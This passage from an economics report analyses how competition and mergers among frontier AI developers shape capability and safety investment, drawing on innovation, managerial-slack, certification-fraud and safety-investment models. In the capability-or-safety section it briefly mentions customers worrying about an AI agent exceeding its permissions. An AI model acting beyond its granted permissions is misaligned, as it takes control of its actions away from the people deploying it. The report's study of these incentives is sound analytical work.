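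That assumption makes it risky to place frontier AI on the British curve. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue, which would give it a score of at least 1.03, while the British industries scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Taken literally, Anthropic's score would mean that it faces more than perfect competition. More likely, a profit margin is a poor measure of competition in an industry that is spending heavily to grow.

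### Does the hump appear elsewhere?

Studies using American data disagree. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among listed manufacturers, with no peak at a middle level of competition. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found such a peak using several measures of innovation, though they stress that it is a correlation.

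*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews the rest of this literature. It lists support for the hump from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and doubts from Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found that innovation simply rose with competition. It explained that laggards at risk of bankruptcy innovate to survive, which offsets the discouragement in the original model. Hashmi suggested that British and American results may differ because British firms were more closely matched, but acknowledged that differences in the data could be responsible.

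Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the hump "has held up reasonably well" but that innovation rises with competition more often than it falls. The second conclusion seems safer to rely on, because Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper and so isn't a neutral judge of the first.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of competition because the experimenter sets its level. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) had students in Zurich play the two-firm game for money. A leader received 200 points a round and a laggard none. Evenly matched players each received 100 points with no competition, 50 with intermediate competition and none with full competition. Players could buy a chance of moving up a step, at a cost that rose with the square of the probability, and laggards got an extra 30 percentage points for free.

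Among pairs whose game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, full competition led evenly matched players to invest 35% more than they did with no competition, and laggards to invest 20% less. Among pairs facing an 80% chance, evenly matched players invested 28% more and laggards 42% less. A laggard who expects the game to end soon has little hope of catching up and then taking the lead. An AI developer that is behind and running short of money may be in a similar position.

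The researchers then had 118 students play 50 rounds at each of the three levels of competition. As the model predicts, evenly matched pairs became rarer as competition increased. But total innovation did not peak at the intermediate level. The leading player in each pair finished on average at step 11.7 with no competition, 12.2 with intermediate and 13.5 with full competition. The generous bonus for laggards may partly explain this, since easy copying can remove the peak in the model too.

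### Fewer firms or less competition?

None of this directly describes a merger between AI developers. A merger changes the number of firms, whereas the 2005 model always has two firms and only the degree of collusion between them changes.

Cavenaile and colleagues fitted a model to American data in which industries can have different numbers of large firms alongside many small ones. Two large firms in the same industry innovate most when they are level or one step apart. A sole large firm does no research because it gains nothing by improving further, although small firms still try to join it at the top. In this model, a merger that left only one frontier developer would stop that developer's research.

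However, the same study estimates that most American industries are on the side of the peak where more concentration would raise innovation. If small firms had competed as strongly after 1994 as they did before, yearly growth would have been 1.8% instead of 2.3%, because innovation would have been less profitable. Weaker competition from small followers can therefore have the opposite effect from losing the last close rival.

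Competition authorities tend to assume that the mergers they worry about would reduce innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, who argued that the most controversial mergers occur in markets that already have little competition. Those markets would be on the rising side of the hump. Direct evidence is thin and mixed. Innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after they were shut down. Its author thinks the cartels helped innovation because their profits paid for research.

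### Capability or safety?

The models so far have only one kind of innovation, but AI developers choose between making their systems more capable and making them safer. The total amount of innovation doesn't show how much of it goes to safety.

Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, study a similar choice in the car industry. In their model, two evenly matched firms sell equally polluting cars, and one of them gets an opportunity to develop a cleaner technology. Buyers will pay extra for a cleaner car because they dislike contributing to pollution. The probability that the firm succeeds, which depends on how much it invests, is

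z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^−δ),

where κ reflects the cost of research, γ is how many times cleaner the new technology is and δ is how much buyers care. Competition and buyers' concern multiply each other. If buyers don't care at all, δ is zero, the second bracket is zero, and the firm does no clean research however fierce the competition.

The same formula can describe any quality that a firm might improve. Take κ = 1 and an advance that doubles the quality in question (γ = 2). Suppose that AI buyers care a good deal about capability (δ = 1), a little about reliability (δ = 0.2) and not at all about protecting strangers (δ = 0). Treating each as the only thing the developer could work on, its chance of making the advance is:

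| | Low competition | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| Reliability | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Protection of strangers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evenly matched developers try to escape competition, but only by improving something buyers compare. These figures show no hump because the firms start every period evenly matched, so there are no laggards to discourage. Adding laggards could produce a hump in the first two rows but not in the third. Total AI research could therefore peak at a middle level of competition while research on external harm stayed at zero.

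The car industry fits the theory fairly well. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues compared the patents of 7,060 firms in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012, using surveys of environmental attitudes in 25 countries. Firms shifted further towards clean patents if environmental concern had grown in the countries that mattered most to them, and this effect was larger where competition was stronger. Plausible increases in concern and competition together had about the same effect as a 17% rise in fuel prices.

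This is encouraging for AI safety in one respect, since most of the benefit of a cleaner car goes to people other than its buyer. Buyers can reward a firm for reducing harm to others if they care about those people and can tell which products are less harmful. But in the model, competition also lowers prices, so people buy more cars, and total pollution can rise even as firms invest more in clean technology. People would also use AI more if it were cheaper, and a safeguard that halved the harm per use would not reduce total harm if use more than doubled.

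Competition can reduce safety research if safety and capability work need the same scarce resource. Suppose that a developer has one team, which can do either a capability project or a safety project, and that both are equally likely to succeed. The safety project would save the developer $30 million a year in expected legal claims, whatever its rivals do. Taking the lead in capability is worth $25 million a year at low competition, as in the first example, $37.5 million at middle competition and $50 million at high competition. The developer therefore chooses the safety project only when competition is low. If it could hire a second team cheaply, it would do both projects, so this crowding out depends on a shortage of experienced researchers, computing power or time before a release.

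The choice reverses if customers see the leading models as equally capable but still worry about an agent exceeding its permissions. A developer could then take the lead by solving that problem, so closer competition would move the team towards safety research. Both cases involve the same escape-competition effect, so knowing that developers are closely matched isn't enough to predict whether they will prioritise capabilities or safety.

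### What data would settle it?

A good test would need figures on how much research each developer does over time, divided into capability, safety that customers value, and protection against external harm. It would also need a better measure of competition than current profit, such as how many customers switch when a rival releases a better model. If all three kinds of research rose and fell together, the level of competition at which total research peaks would be a fair guide to where safety research peaks. If safety's share of research fell as rivals caught up with the leader, competition would be shifting research away from safety as well as changing the total amount.

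There are too few frontier developers to show much on their own. Three developers observed for four years would provide 12 yearly observations, compared with 354 in the British study, and all 12 might lie on the same side of any peak. Researchers could get more variation by comparing products, because one developer may face close rivals in coding and few in medicine. The car study did something similar by weighting each country by its importance to each firm. Outside shocks, such as a rival's exit or an unexpectedly strong open-weight release, would help separate cause from effect. Comparing products would work for safety research specific to one product, but much of the work on catastrophic risk applies to a developer's whole range.

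An experiment would be easier. Researchers could repeat the Zurich game with two investments, one that moves a player ahead and another that only reduces losses to bystanders. They could vary the level of competition and whether buyers reward the second investment. Students playing for about $50 don't face the same pressures as a company worth hundreds of billions, but the game could at least show whether competition crowds out the second investment when players have a limited budget.

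## Do managers sheltered from competition neglect safety?

Most of the models so far treat a firm as a single decision-maker seeking profit. But in a large company, managers make most decisions, and they usually own little of the business. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He meant that managers whose firm has no rivals may take part of the rent as an easier job. Managerial slack is the freedom managers have to do this, or to pursue other personal aims, when neither owners nor rivals put pressure on them.

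The monopolist in the first example earned $1.8 billion of rent by selling 800 million customer-months at $8. If its managers let the cost of serving a customer rise from $2 to $4 a month, the company would still make $200 million. A developer that breaks even at $5 would lose money as soon as its costs rose and its rivals' didn't.

Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that waste inside firms matters much more than the losses economists usually study, which come from producing the wrong amounts of things. He later estimated that this waste was up to 30 times as large in some cases (Leibenstein, in *This Week's Citation Classic*). Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that the article "created a firestorm of criticism", with George Stigler at the forefront. Stigler objected that a manager who takes it easy is producing leisure for himself, so nothing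 is wasted. That may be right as economics, but a known fault in a product stays uncorrected whether or not the manager's leisure counts as waste.

### Why rivals might keep managers on their toes

One reason is that competition leaves managers less money to waste. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $80 to make, and the owners are content as long as the manager reports a profit of $20 a unit. Then cheaper chips cut the cost to $70. A monopoly's manager can waste the whole $10 and still report $20. If rivals get the cheaper chips too, they expand, and the price falls to, say, $92. The manager can now waste only $2. *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) formalised this argument, but it assumed that managers care only about earning enough to get by. *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack* (Scharfstein, 1988) showed that competition can increase this waste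 under different assumptions about what managers want.

When a firm has rivals, its owners can also compare its managers with theirs. Farrell, in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, argued that a monopoly loses efficiency because it can't compare its top managers with those of other firms. This seems to apply well to AI safety. If a sole developer's staff report few dangerous faults in a new model, the board can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the staff didn't look hard. If a rival found three times as many in a similar model, the board would have a reason to ask how thoroughly its own staff had looked.

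Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997) shows that competition also makes managers work harder by threatening the firm with bankruptcy, but that it reduces the profits that make their effort worth paying for. Suppose a manager finds being diligent as unpleasant as losing $3 million, and losing the job as unpleasant as losing $10 million. The owners can pay a bonus for diligence, and the bonus can be smaller if laziness might bankrupt the firm and end the manager's job.

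| | One seller | A few rivals | Many rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra risk of bankruptcy if the manager is lazy | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Bonus needed for diligence | $3.0m | $1.5m | $1.0m |
| Value of diligence to the owners | $2.5m | $2.0m | $0.5m |
| Do the owners pay for it? | No | Yes | No |

In Schmidt's example, too, managers' effort can rise as the first competitors enter and fall once competition becomes too intense. Theory therefore doesn't predict whether a merger among three or four AI developers would make their managers more or less diligent.

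### What happened when managers became harder to remove

The best-known evidence comes from American laws against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes over a company against its board's wishes and usually replaces the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that stop a large new shareholder from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years, unless the board agrees beforehand. Many buyers relied on such sales to repay the money they had borrowed for the takeover, so the laws made managers' jobs safer.

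Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever they operate. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used this to separate the laws' effects from local economic conditions. For example, one factory in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection. The study followed the factories of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995.

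In protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Companies had been closing or selling about 9% of their plants each year and opening or buying about 6.5%. Both rates fell by roughly 2 percentage points, so companies stayed about the same size while their plants grew older. Productivity fell by just over one percentile in the industry ranking. The return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, though the last result almost disappears if large and small plants are allowed to follow different trends. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager wasn't trying to build an empire and preferred to avoid hard decisions, such as facing down a union or finding a site for a new factory.

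Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested whether competition could discipline managers as takeovers had. They compared 10,960 companies in industries with different levels of concentration, measured by the sum of firms' squared market shares. After the anti-takeover laws passed, the average company's yearly return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points, from a typical level of 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by only 0.1 in the least concentrated fifth. Wages, overheads and input costs rose only in concentrated industries. Investment, acquisitions and research spending showed no clear change anywhere.

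On this measure, three equal AI developers would score 0.33 and two would score 0.5, compared with an average of 0.48 in the most concentrated fifth. The frontier is thus already fairly concentrated, but its leading firms still compete hard, which the index doesn't measure.

There are serious doubts about the method. *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) points out that 38 states had even stronger antitakeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982, so managers were already protected in many of the years these studies treat as "unprotected". The paper re-examines seven supposed effects of the later laws, including the fall in return on assets. With better legal controls, four of the seven were no longer statistically significant, and five of the seven appeared mainly among companies that had lobbied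 for the laws.

Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, tried to answer these objections by measuring how much shareholders valued an extra dollar of company cash. At the average company, that dollar was worth about 62 cents before the laws and 24 cents more afterwards, perhaps because customers and partners trust a company more when a raider can't break it up. But in concentrated industries with little threat from imports, the dollar's value fell by 26 to 30 cents, apparently because investors expected managers there to waste the money. The case for slack in concentrated industries still looks reasonable, but the amount of slack is much less certain than the early studies suggested, and none of these studies measured safety.

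### Neglect or caution?

Managers who want a quiet life could make AI more dangerous by delaying repairs, much as they might keep an old factory open to avoid a fight. Suppose a deployed model has a known fault with a 2% chance each month of causing a serious incident. If managers take six months to fix it instead of one because they want to avoid a quarrel with the product team, the total risk rises from 2% to about 11%.

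But the same managers also opened fewer factories. At an AI developer, similar reluctance could mean fewer launches of untried systems. Slack might therefore keep faulty models in service longer but also delay the next, more powerful ones.

Sheltered managers may also take fewer risks. Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, found that after the same laws passed, companies' share prices became about 5% less volatile and their cash holdings rose by 13%. The companies made 27% more acquisitions, mostly in industries new to them, and the deals tended to lower the buyer's share price. The extra deals came from companies at greater risk of financial distress, which suggests that managers were protecting themselves. Giroud and Mueller had found no increase in acquisitions and no fall in risk. Gormley and Matsa argue that the earlier work missed the increase in acquisitions because of statistical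 errors.

These managers reduced the risk to the company and their own jobs. *Growing out of trouble?*, another article by Gormley and Matsa, studied companies that faced liability because their workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. Those companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with strong cash flows. Such a purchase helps a manager survive the lawsuits but does not improve the workers' health. A cautious AI executive might likewise build up cash and buy a steady software business without making any model safer.

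Slack also lets managers spend more on safety than profit justifies, just as rents let owners do so. The wage results show that when managers have money to spare, it mostly benefits the white-collar staff they work with. Strangers threatened by a future catastrophe have no access to managers unless the staff speak up for them.

### Competing for talent

Firms also compete for staff. Bénabou and Tirole (2013), in *Bonus Culture*, model employees who divide their effort between work that is easy to measure, such as sales, and work that isn't, such as managing risk. Employers can't tell directly who is most talented, so competing firms offer large bonuses for measured results, which appeal most to the best people. Those bonuses draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. An employer with no rivals sets bonuses too low, because that lets it keep more of what its best staff produce.

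In a simplified example of the trade-off, a researcher does a units of capability work and b units of safety checks. She earns a bonus of y for each unit of capability work and gets satisfaction worth 2 from each unit of checks, but her effort subtracts a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2 from these benefits. Her best choice is a = 4(y − 1)/3 and b = (8 − 2y)/3. Her employer gains 3 from each unit of capability work and 2 from each unit of checks. Suppose a sole employer would set y = 1 and fierce rivals would set y = 3.

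| | Sole employer | Moderate competition | Fierce competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus rate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Capability work | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Safety checks | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Value to researcher and employer | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Value if each check also saves strangers 2 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 |

A middle level of competition is best if the strangers are left out, which matches Bénabou and Tirole's general result. Once the strangers are included, the sole employer's weak bonuses are best, because they leave the researcher free to do the checks she cares about.

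In a suggestive case from banking, Bénabou and Tirole quote an account of how investment banks, losing staff to hedge funds, moved into trading on their own behalf, which grew from under 20% of revenue in 1998 to 45% in 2006. Competition for customers can also increase performance pay. When the pound rose suddenly in 1996, British firms in some sectors faced much stiffer foreign competition. *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?* (Cuñat and Guadalupe, 2005) found that pay in those sectors then depended more on performance, especially for executives.

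However, competition between employers is helpful or harmless in the version of Bénabou and Tirole's model where employees are equally talented but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured work. AI developers compete for both talent and conscientiousness, so the effect of a merger on safety work depends partly on which trait is scarce enough to drive the bidding.

### Who decides how the rent is spent?

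A founder with most of the votes can spend monopoly rents on safety without asking anyone. If he owns 10% of the shares, $1 billion of safety work costs him $100 million and the other shareholders $900 million. He would bear the same share of the cost of a vanity project. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Both companies are ordinary business corporations. No hostile bidder can remove these founders, so competition for customers and staff is one of the few pressures on them, and consolidation would weaken that pressure.

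As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a duty to balance profit against other interests, but few people can enforce it. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue to enforce it, not people whom an AI system might harm. The charter therefore does more to protect directors who choose to spend on safety than to compel reluctant ones to do so. In 2023 Anthropic added another check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to elect most of its board.

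In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, so it too stands to lose money when safety work reduces profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, secured a commitment that directors would consider only the nonprofit's mission when deciding safety and security questions. This gives public officials a means of pressing OpenAI that they don't have with a founder.

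Formal control may still fail when staff can leave. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Having fewer rival employers would have strengthened the board's position, but it would also have made it harder for employees to protest against careless managers.

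## Do customers make AI developers compete on safety?

Customers, like employees, can punish a careless developer by leaving. Many customers are businesses that build products on the developer's model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model. Nikita Tsoy works out how much of this extra willingness to pay reaches the developer in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

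### One provider, several competing firms

Tsoy's model has a single AI provider, whose system several competing firms use. They act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured by the data it collects for the purpose.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do for its own product.
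4. The firms choose how much to produce, which determines their prices.

Everyone anticipates the later steps. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines and lost reputation. A firm's cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The second term is the cost of accidents, which falls as a power of the data, as a language model's errors tend to do. The exponent β sets how fast it falls. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general safety data help less with a firm's particular task than data the firm collects itself.

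Let A be the profit a firm gains when its unit cost falls by a dollar, and λ the price it pays for each batch of data. The firm adds data until its total, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the provider has already passed that level, the firm does no safety work of its own. Below that level, extra work by the provider replaces work the firm would have done, so the product is equally safe.

Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because of the business-stealing effect. The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little. Its work saves money for every firm, but it recovers only the share of the savings that it wins in bargaining. If it charges a flat subscription on top of running costs, and the firms still do some safety work themselves, it chooses

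n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's share of the gains from a deal, and λₚ is its own cost per batch. The cheapest way for the whole industry to reach the firms' target is the same expression without φ.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose four firms each sell 1.1 million units of fairly similar products (γ = 0.8, where 1 would mean identical). Tsoy's formulas then imply that a $1 cut in one firm's unit cost raises its profit by $1.5 million but the industry's by only $0.5 million, because its rivals lose $1 million. Accidents cost $2 a unit with the base model. The model's existing safety counts as one batch of data, and doubling the data halves accident costs (β = 1). Sixteen batches from the provider are worth four of a firm's own (ρ = 1/2). A batch costs a firm $30,000 and the provider $7,500, and the firm and the provider split the gains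 from a deal evenly.

Each firm wants a total worth 10 batches. The provider stops at 16 batches, which are worth 4 to each firm, so each firm adds 6 of its own. Accident costs fall to 20 cents a unit.

If the provider went on to 64 batches, worth 8 to each firm, the firms would need to add only 2. The provider would spend another $360,000 and save the firms a total of $480,000. But it would recover only half of that saving, $240,000, through higher fees, so it declines.

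If the provider and the firms planned together to maximise their total profit, the provider would do all the safety work and stop at a level worth 6.4 batches, where accidents would cost 31 cents a unit. Competition between the firms therefore makes the product safer than a cartel would. It even raises safety slightly above 9.5 batches, the level that maximises the combined gains of buyers and producers, although this measure leaves out any harm that the firms don't pay for.

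The number of firms also matters. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Firms using the model | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's contribution (in firm batches) | 2 | 4 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Each firm's own batches | 9.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident cost per unit | 17 cents | 20 cents | 25 cents | 24 cents |

As the number of firms grows, each sells less and has less reason to pay for safety, while the provider's work benefits more customers. Once there are eight firms, the provider does all the safety work, and any further firms make the product slightly safer.

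These firms are the AI developer's customers, and consolidation among developers works differently. Tsoy argues that adding providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, because a second provider only gives each firm a better alternative when it bargains. That seems too strong if the providers divide the customers between them. With sixteen firms and two providers serving eight each, the same formulas give a contribution worth only 6.6 batches, and accidents cost 30 cents a unit. Merging the two providers would cut the accident cost to 24 cents a unit. With four firms, the merger would not change the product, because the firms already make up for whatever the provider leaves undone.

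Firms in this extension choose a provider before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't win customers by being safer. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. A catastrophe that mostly hurts third parties would add little to b, the accident cost that is the only reason to invest in safety in this model.

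### Can a minimum safety rule make things worse?

Tsoy considers two kinds of rule, assuming that auditors always catch violations. In the four-firm example, a minimum below 10 batches for the finished product has no effect. If the minimum is 12, each firm adds 8 batches instead of 6, and the provider does as much as before. A minimum for the provider's model can't reduce the product's safety either. Requiring 64 batches would save the industry $120,000 without changing the product's safety, though the provider would lose money. A very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI.

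In the simplest version of the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a general developer raises a system's safety to x, and then a specialist company adapts the system and raises its safety to y. The product earns revenue equal to y. The developer's cost is x² and the specialist's is (y − x)².

Suppose the two companies have agreed to split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist brings the product up to 0.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway. The developer then earns 0.20 instead of 0.19, while the product's safety falls by a fifth. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, and a lower one has no effect. Laufer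 and colleagues prove that for any division of the revenue, except one where a single company takes all of it, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25 instead of 0.19. Both would have preferred this from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

The order of moves probably explains much of the disagreement. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before either does any work, so the developer keeps its half even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, the provider works first and bargains afterwards, so it has to accept a lower fee if it leaves more safety work to its customers. Tsoy's order seems closer to the situation of a developer that sets its price when it releases an AI model, provided that customers can tell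 how much safety work it has left them.

### When can customers reward a safer developer?

For customers to push developers into competing on safety, they have to notice differences in safety, care about them and be able to switch. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year from each of 1,000 business customers, and its model becomes less safe than a rival's. If half of the customers notice, 40% of those care enough to leave, and half of those can move their systems, the developer loses 100 customers and $100 million a year. A $50 million safety programme that prevented this would pay for itself. If only a tenth of the customers noticed, the developer would lose $20 million and skip the programme. (The pressure comes from the customers closest to leaving, as in Spence's analysis of quality, and the average customer may have quite different worries.)

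Even customers with a lot at stake struggle to judge whether an AI system is safe. Imperial College London examined how British defence and security bodies buy AI assurance, meaning independent checks on a system. These bodies often lack the skilled staff they need to assess providers' claims. Confusion about the services on offer, barriers to sharing information and slow procurement also reduce their demand for outside checks. Ordinary businesses are unlikely to do better. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance as a way to demonstrate that systems are trustworthy. In an earlier report, the government had promised to "drive demand" for assurance, which suggests that existing demand was too weak.

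Some harms stay hidden even after they happen, and customers can't leave a developer over an accident that nobody connects to its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

Switching is easier for some customers than for others. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86% of respondents used ChatGPT and 77% used Gemini, so more than half must have used both. A consumer who already uses two assistants can easily drop one. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, found that switching was getting harder, and that many companies still used older OpenAI models because these worked well enough. Business customers are probably better than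 consumers at judging safety, but they may find it harder to act on what they learn.

### What if customers want less safety?

The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust aren't the testing station's customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete on price.

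About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. So with each extra rival, roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

Several findings suggest that stations were lenient because they feared losing customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch. New stations, about three-quarters of which closed within two years, responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established stations did. An AI start-up that is short of customers might likewise be the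 first to relax its safeguards.

Rivals also had almost no effect for cars built from 2001 onwards, because the rules for those cars left mechanics less room to rig the test. The number of competitors may therefore be less of a concern where an outsider can verify that a safeguard works.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found much larger effects in Chile, where about half of the local markets had a single testing firm. They studied 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a competitor entered, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so existing firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Misreporting rose most when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona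 and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors.

The Chilean inspections covered both emissions and safety faults such as bad brakes, and pass rates rose by about the same amount for each. Air pollution near the affected markets then rose by about 20%, but road accidents did not detectably change, possibly because drivers learn about faulty brakes even when the car passes, and repair them or drive more carefully. They have much less reason to repair an exhaust. Competition therefore seems to have weakened both checks but done lasting damage mainly where the harm fell on people other than the driver.

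Some customers use AI in ways that harm other people rather than themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. Even law-abiding users may prefer a model that refuses less. Better information and easier switching then make safety worse, because these customers can find the most permissive developer and move to it.

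Suppose a filter against biological weapons work also blocks some legitimate research, and a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales would lose 2% of them to a rival without a filter. Keeping the filter would cost the developer $1 billion in sales a year. A monopolist would lose only the customers who would rather have no AI model than a filtered one.

But Chile's monopolists also had a reason to be strict, because the government could take away their right to operate. A monopoly AI developer would be less tempted to drop the filter to win customers, but it might still do so to cut computing costs if no law required the filter.

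### Do business customers pay for safer AI?

There is very little direct evidence on whether customers make AI developers compete on safety. No survey or contract study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much more businesses pay for a model with fewer accidents, or how many switch suppliers because of safety. The available surveys mostly cover related questions.

In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum of how organisations choose AI vendors, 51% chose data handling and privacy controls as a top criterion and 45% chose price. In Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an online poll of only 70 people, 36% chose performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other systems, and 23% data privacy and security. Safety itself wasn't an option in the Gartner poll. Businesses evidently care about some kinds of safety, since wrong answers and leaked data hurt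 them directly, but neither survey is much evidence that they care about harm to strangers.

People can tell a pollster that something matters without giving anything up for it. A better method is to make them choose between products at different prices, as *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* did with consumers. Its hypothetical AI plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Researchers could similarly ask businesses to choose between hypothetical plans with different accident rates.

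Contracts show how much protection customers have obtained from AI vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* observes that vendors often set the terms on risk and liability in their own favour. In March 2025 figures that Sneider attributes to TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, and only 17% of contracts guarantee that the product matches its documentation. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* reports that customers can sometimes buy more protection, because more expensive enterprise plans can come with higher liability caps.

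In Tsoy's model, caps on a provider's liability wouldn't affect safety, because fees would adjust to offset them, much as prices do in the standard model of product safety. But if customers can't tell how safe the AI model is when they bargain, a provider with capped liability can neglect safety without having to lower its fee.

Customers may be starting to win better contract terms. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company, lists audit rights and incident notification among the clauses that are becoming standard. Accuracy guarantees and liability for a model's false statements are still disputed. Audit rights look the most useful of these for competition on safety, because they help customers find out what they are buying.

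## Do more rivals make a race for powerful AI less safe?

AI developers compete to sell existing products, but they also compete to be first with far more capable systems. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this second kind of competition as a race for a prize. In these models, speed raises a developer's chance of winning, safety work slows the developer down, and all developers share the risk of catastrophe.

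In this report's opening example, two developers would each rush a release as rivals but would both test under a single owner. Race models can also show what happens when five developers become three, or three become two, but their results differ. In some models almost any extra rival adds danger, while in another a race between two developers can be more dangerous than a race between five.

### When only the winner can cause a catastrophe

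*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team's ability c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

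The number μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is 5, the most skilled team can be almost 5 points ahead of the least skilled, while a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point. If μ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping all its precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

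Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(en),

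or complete safety if this exceeds 1. An extra team leaves the gain unchanged and shrinks the loss, so every team takes fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own abilities or everyone's. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

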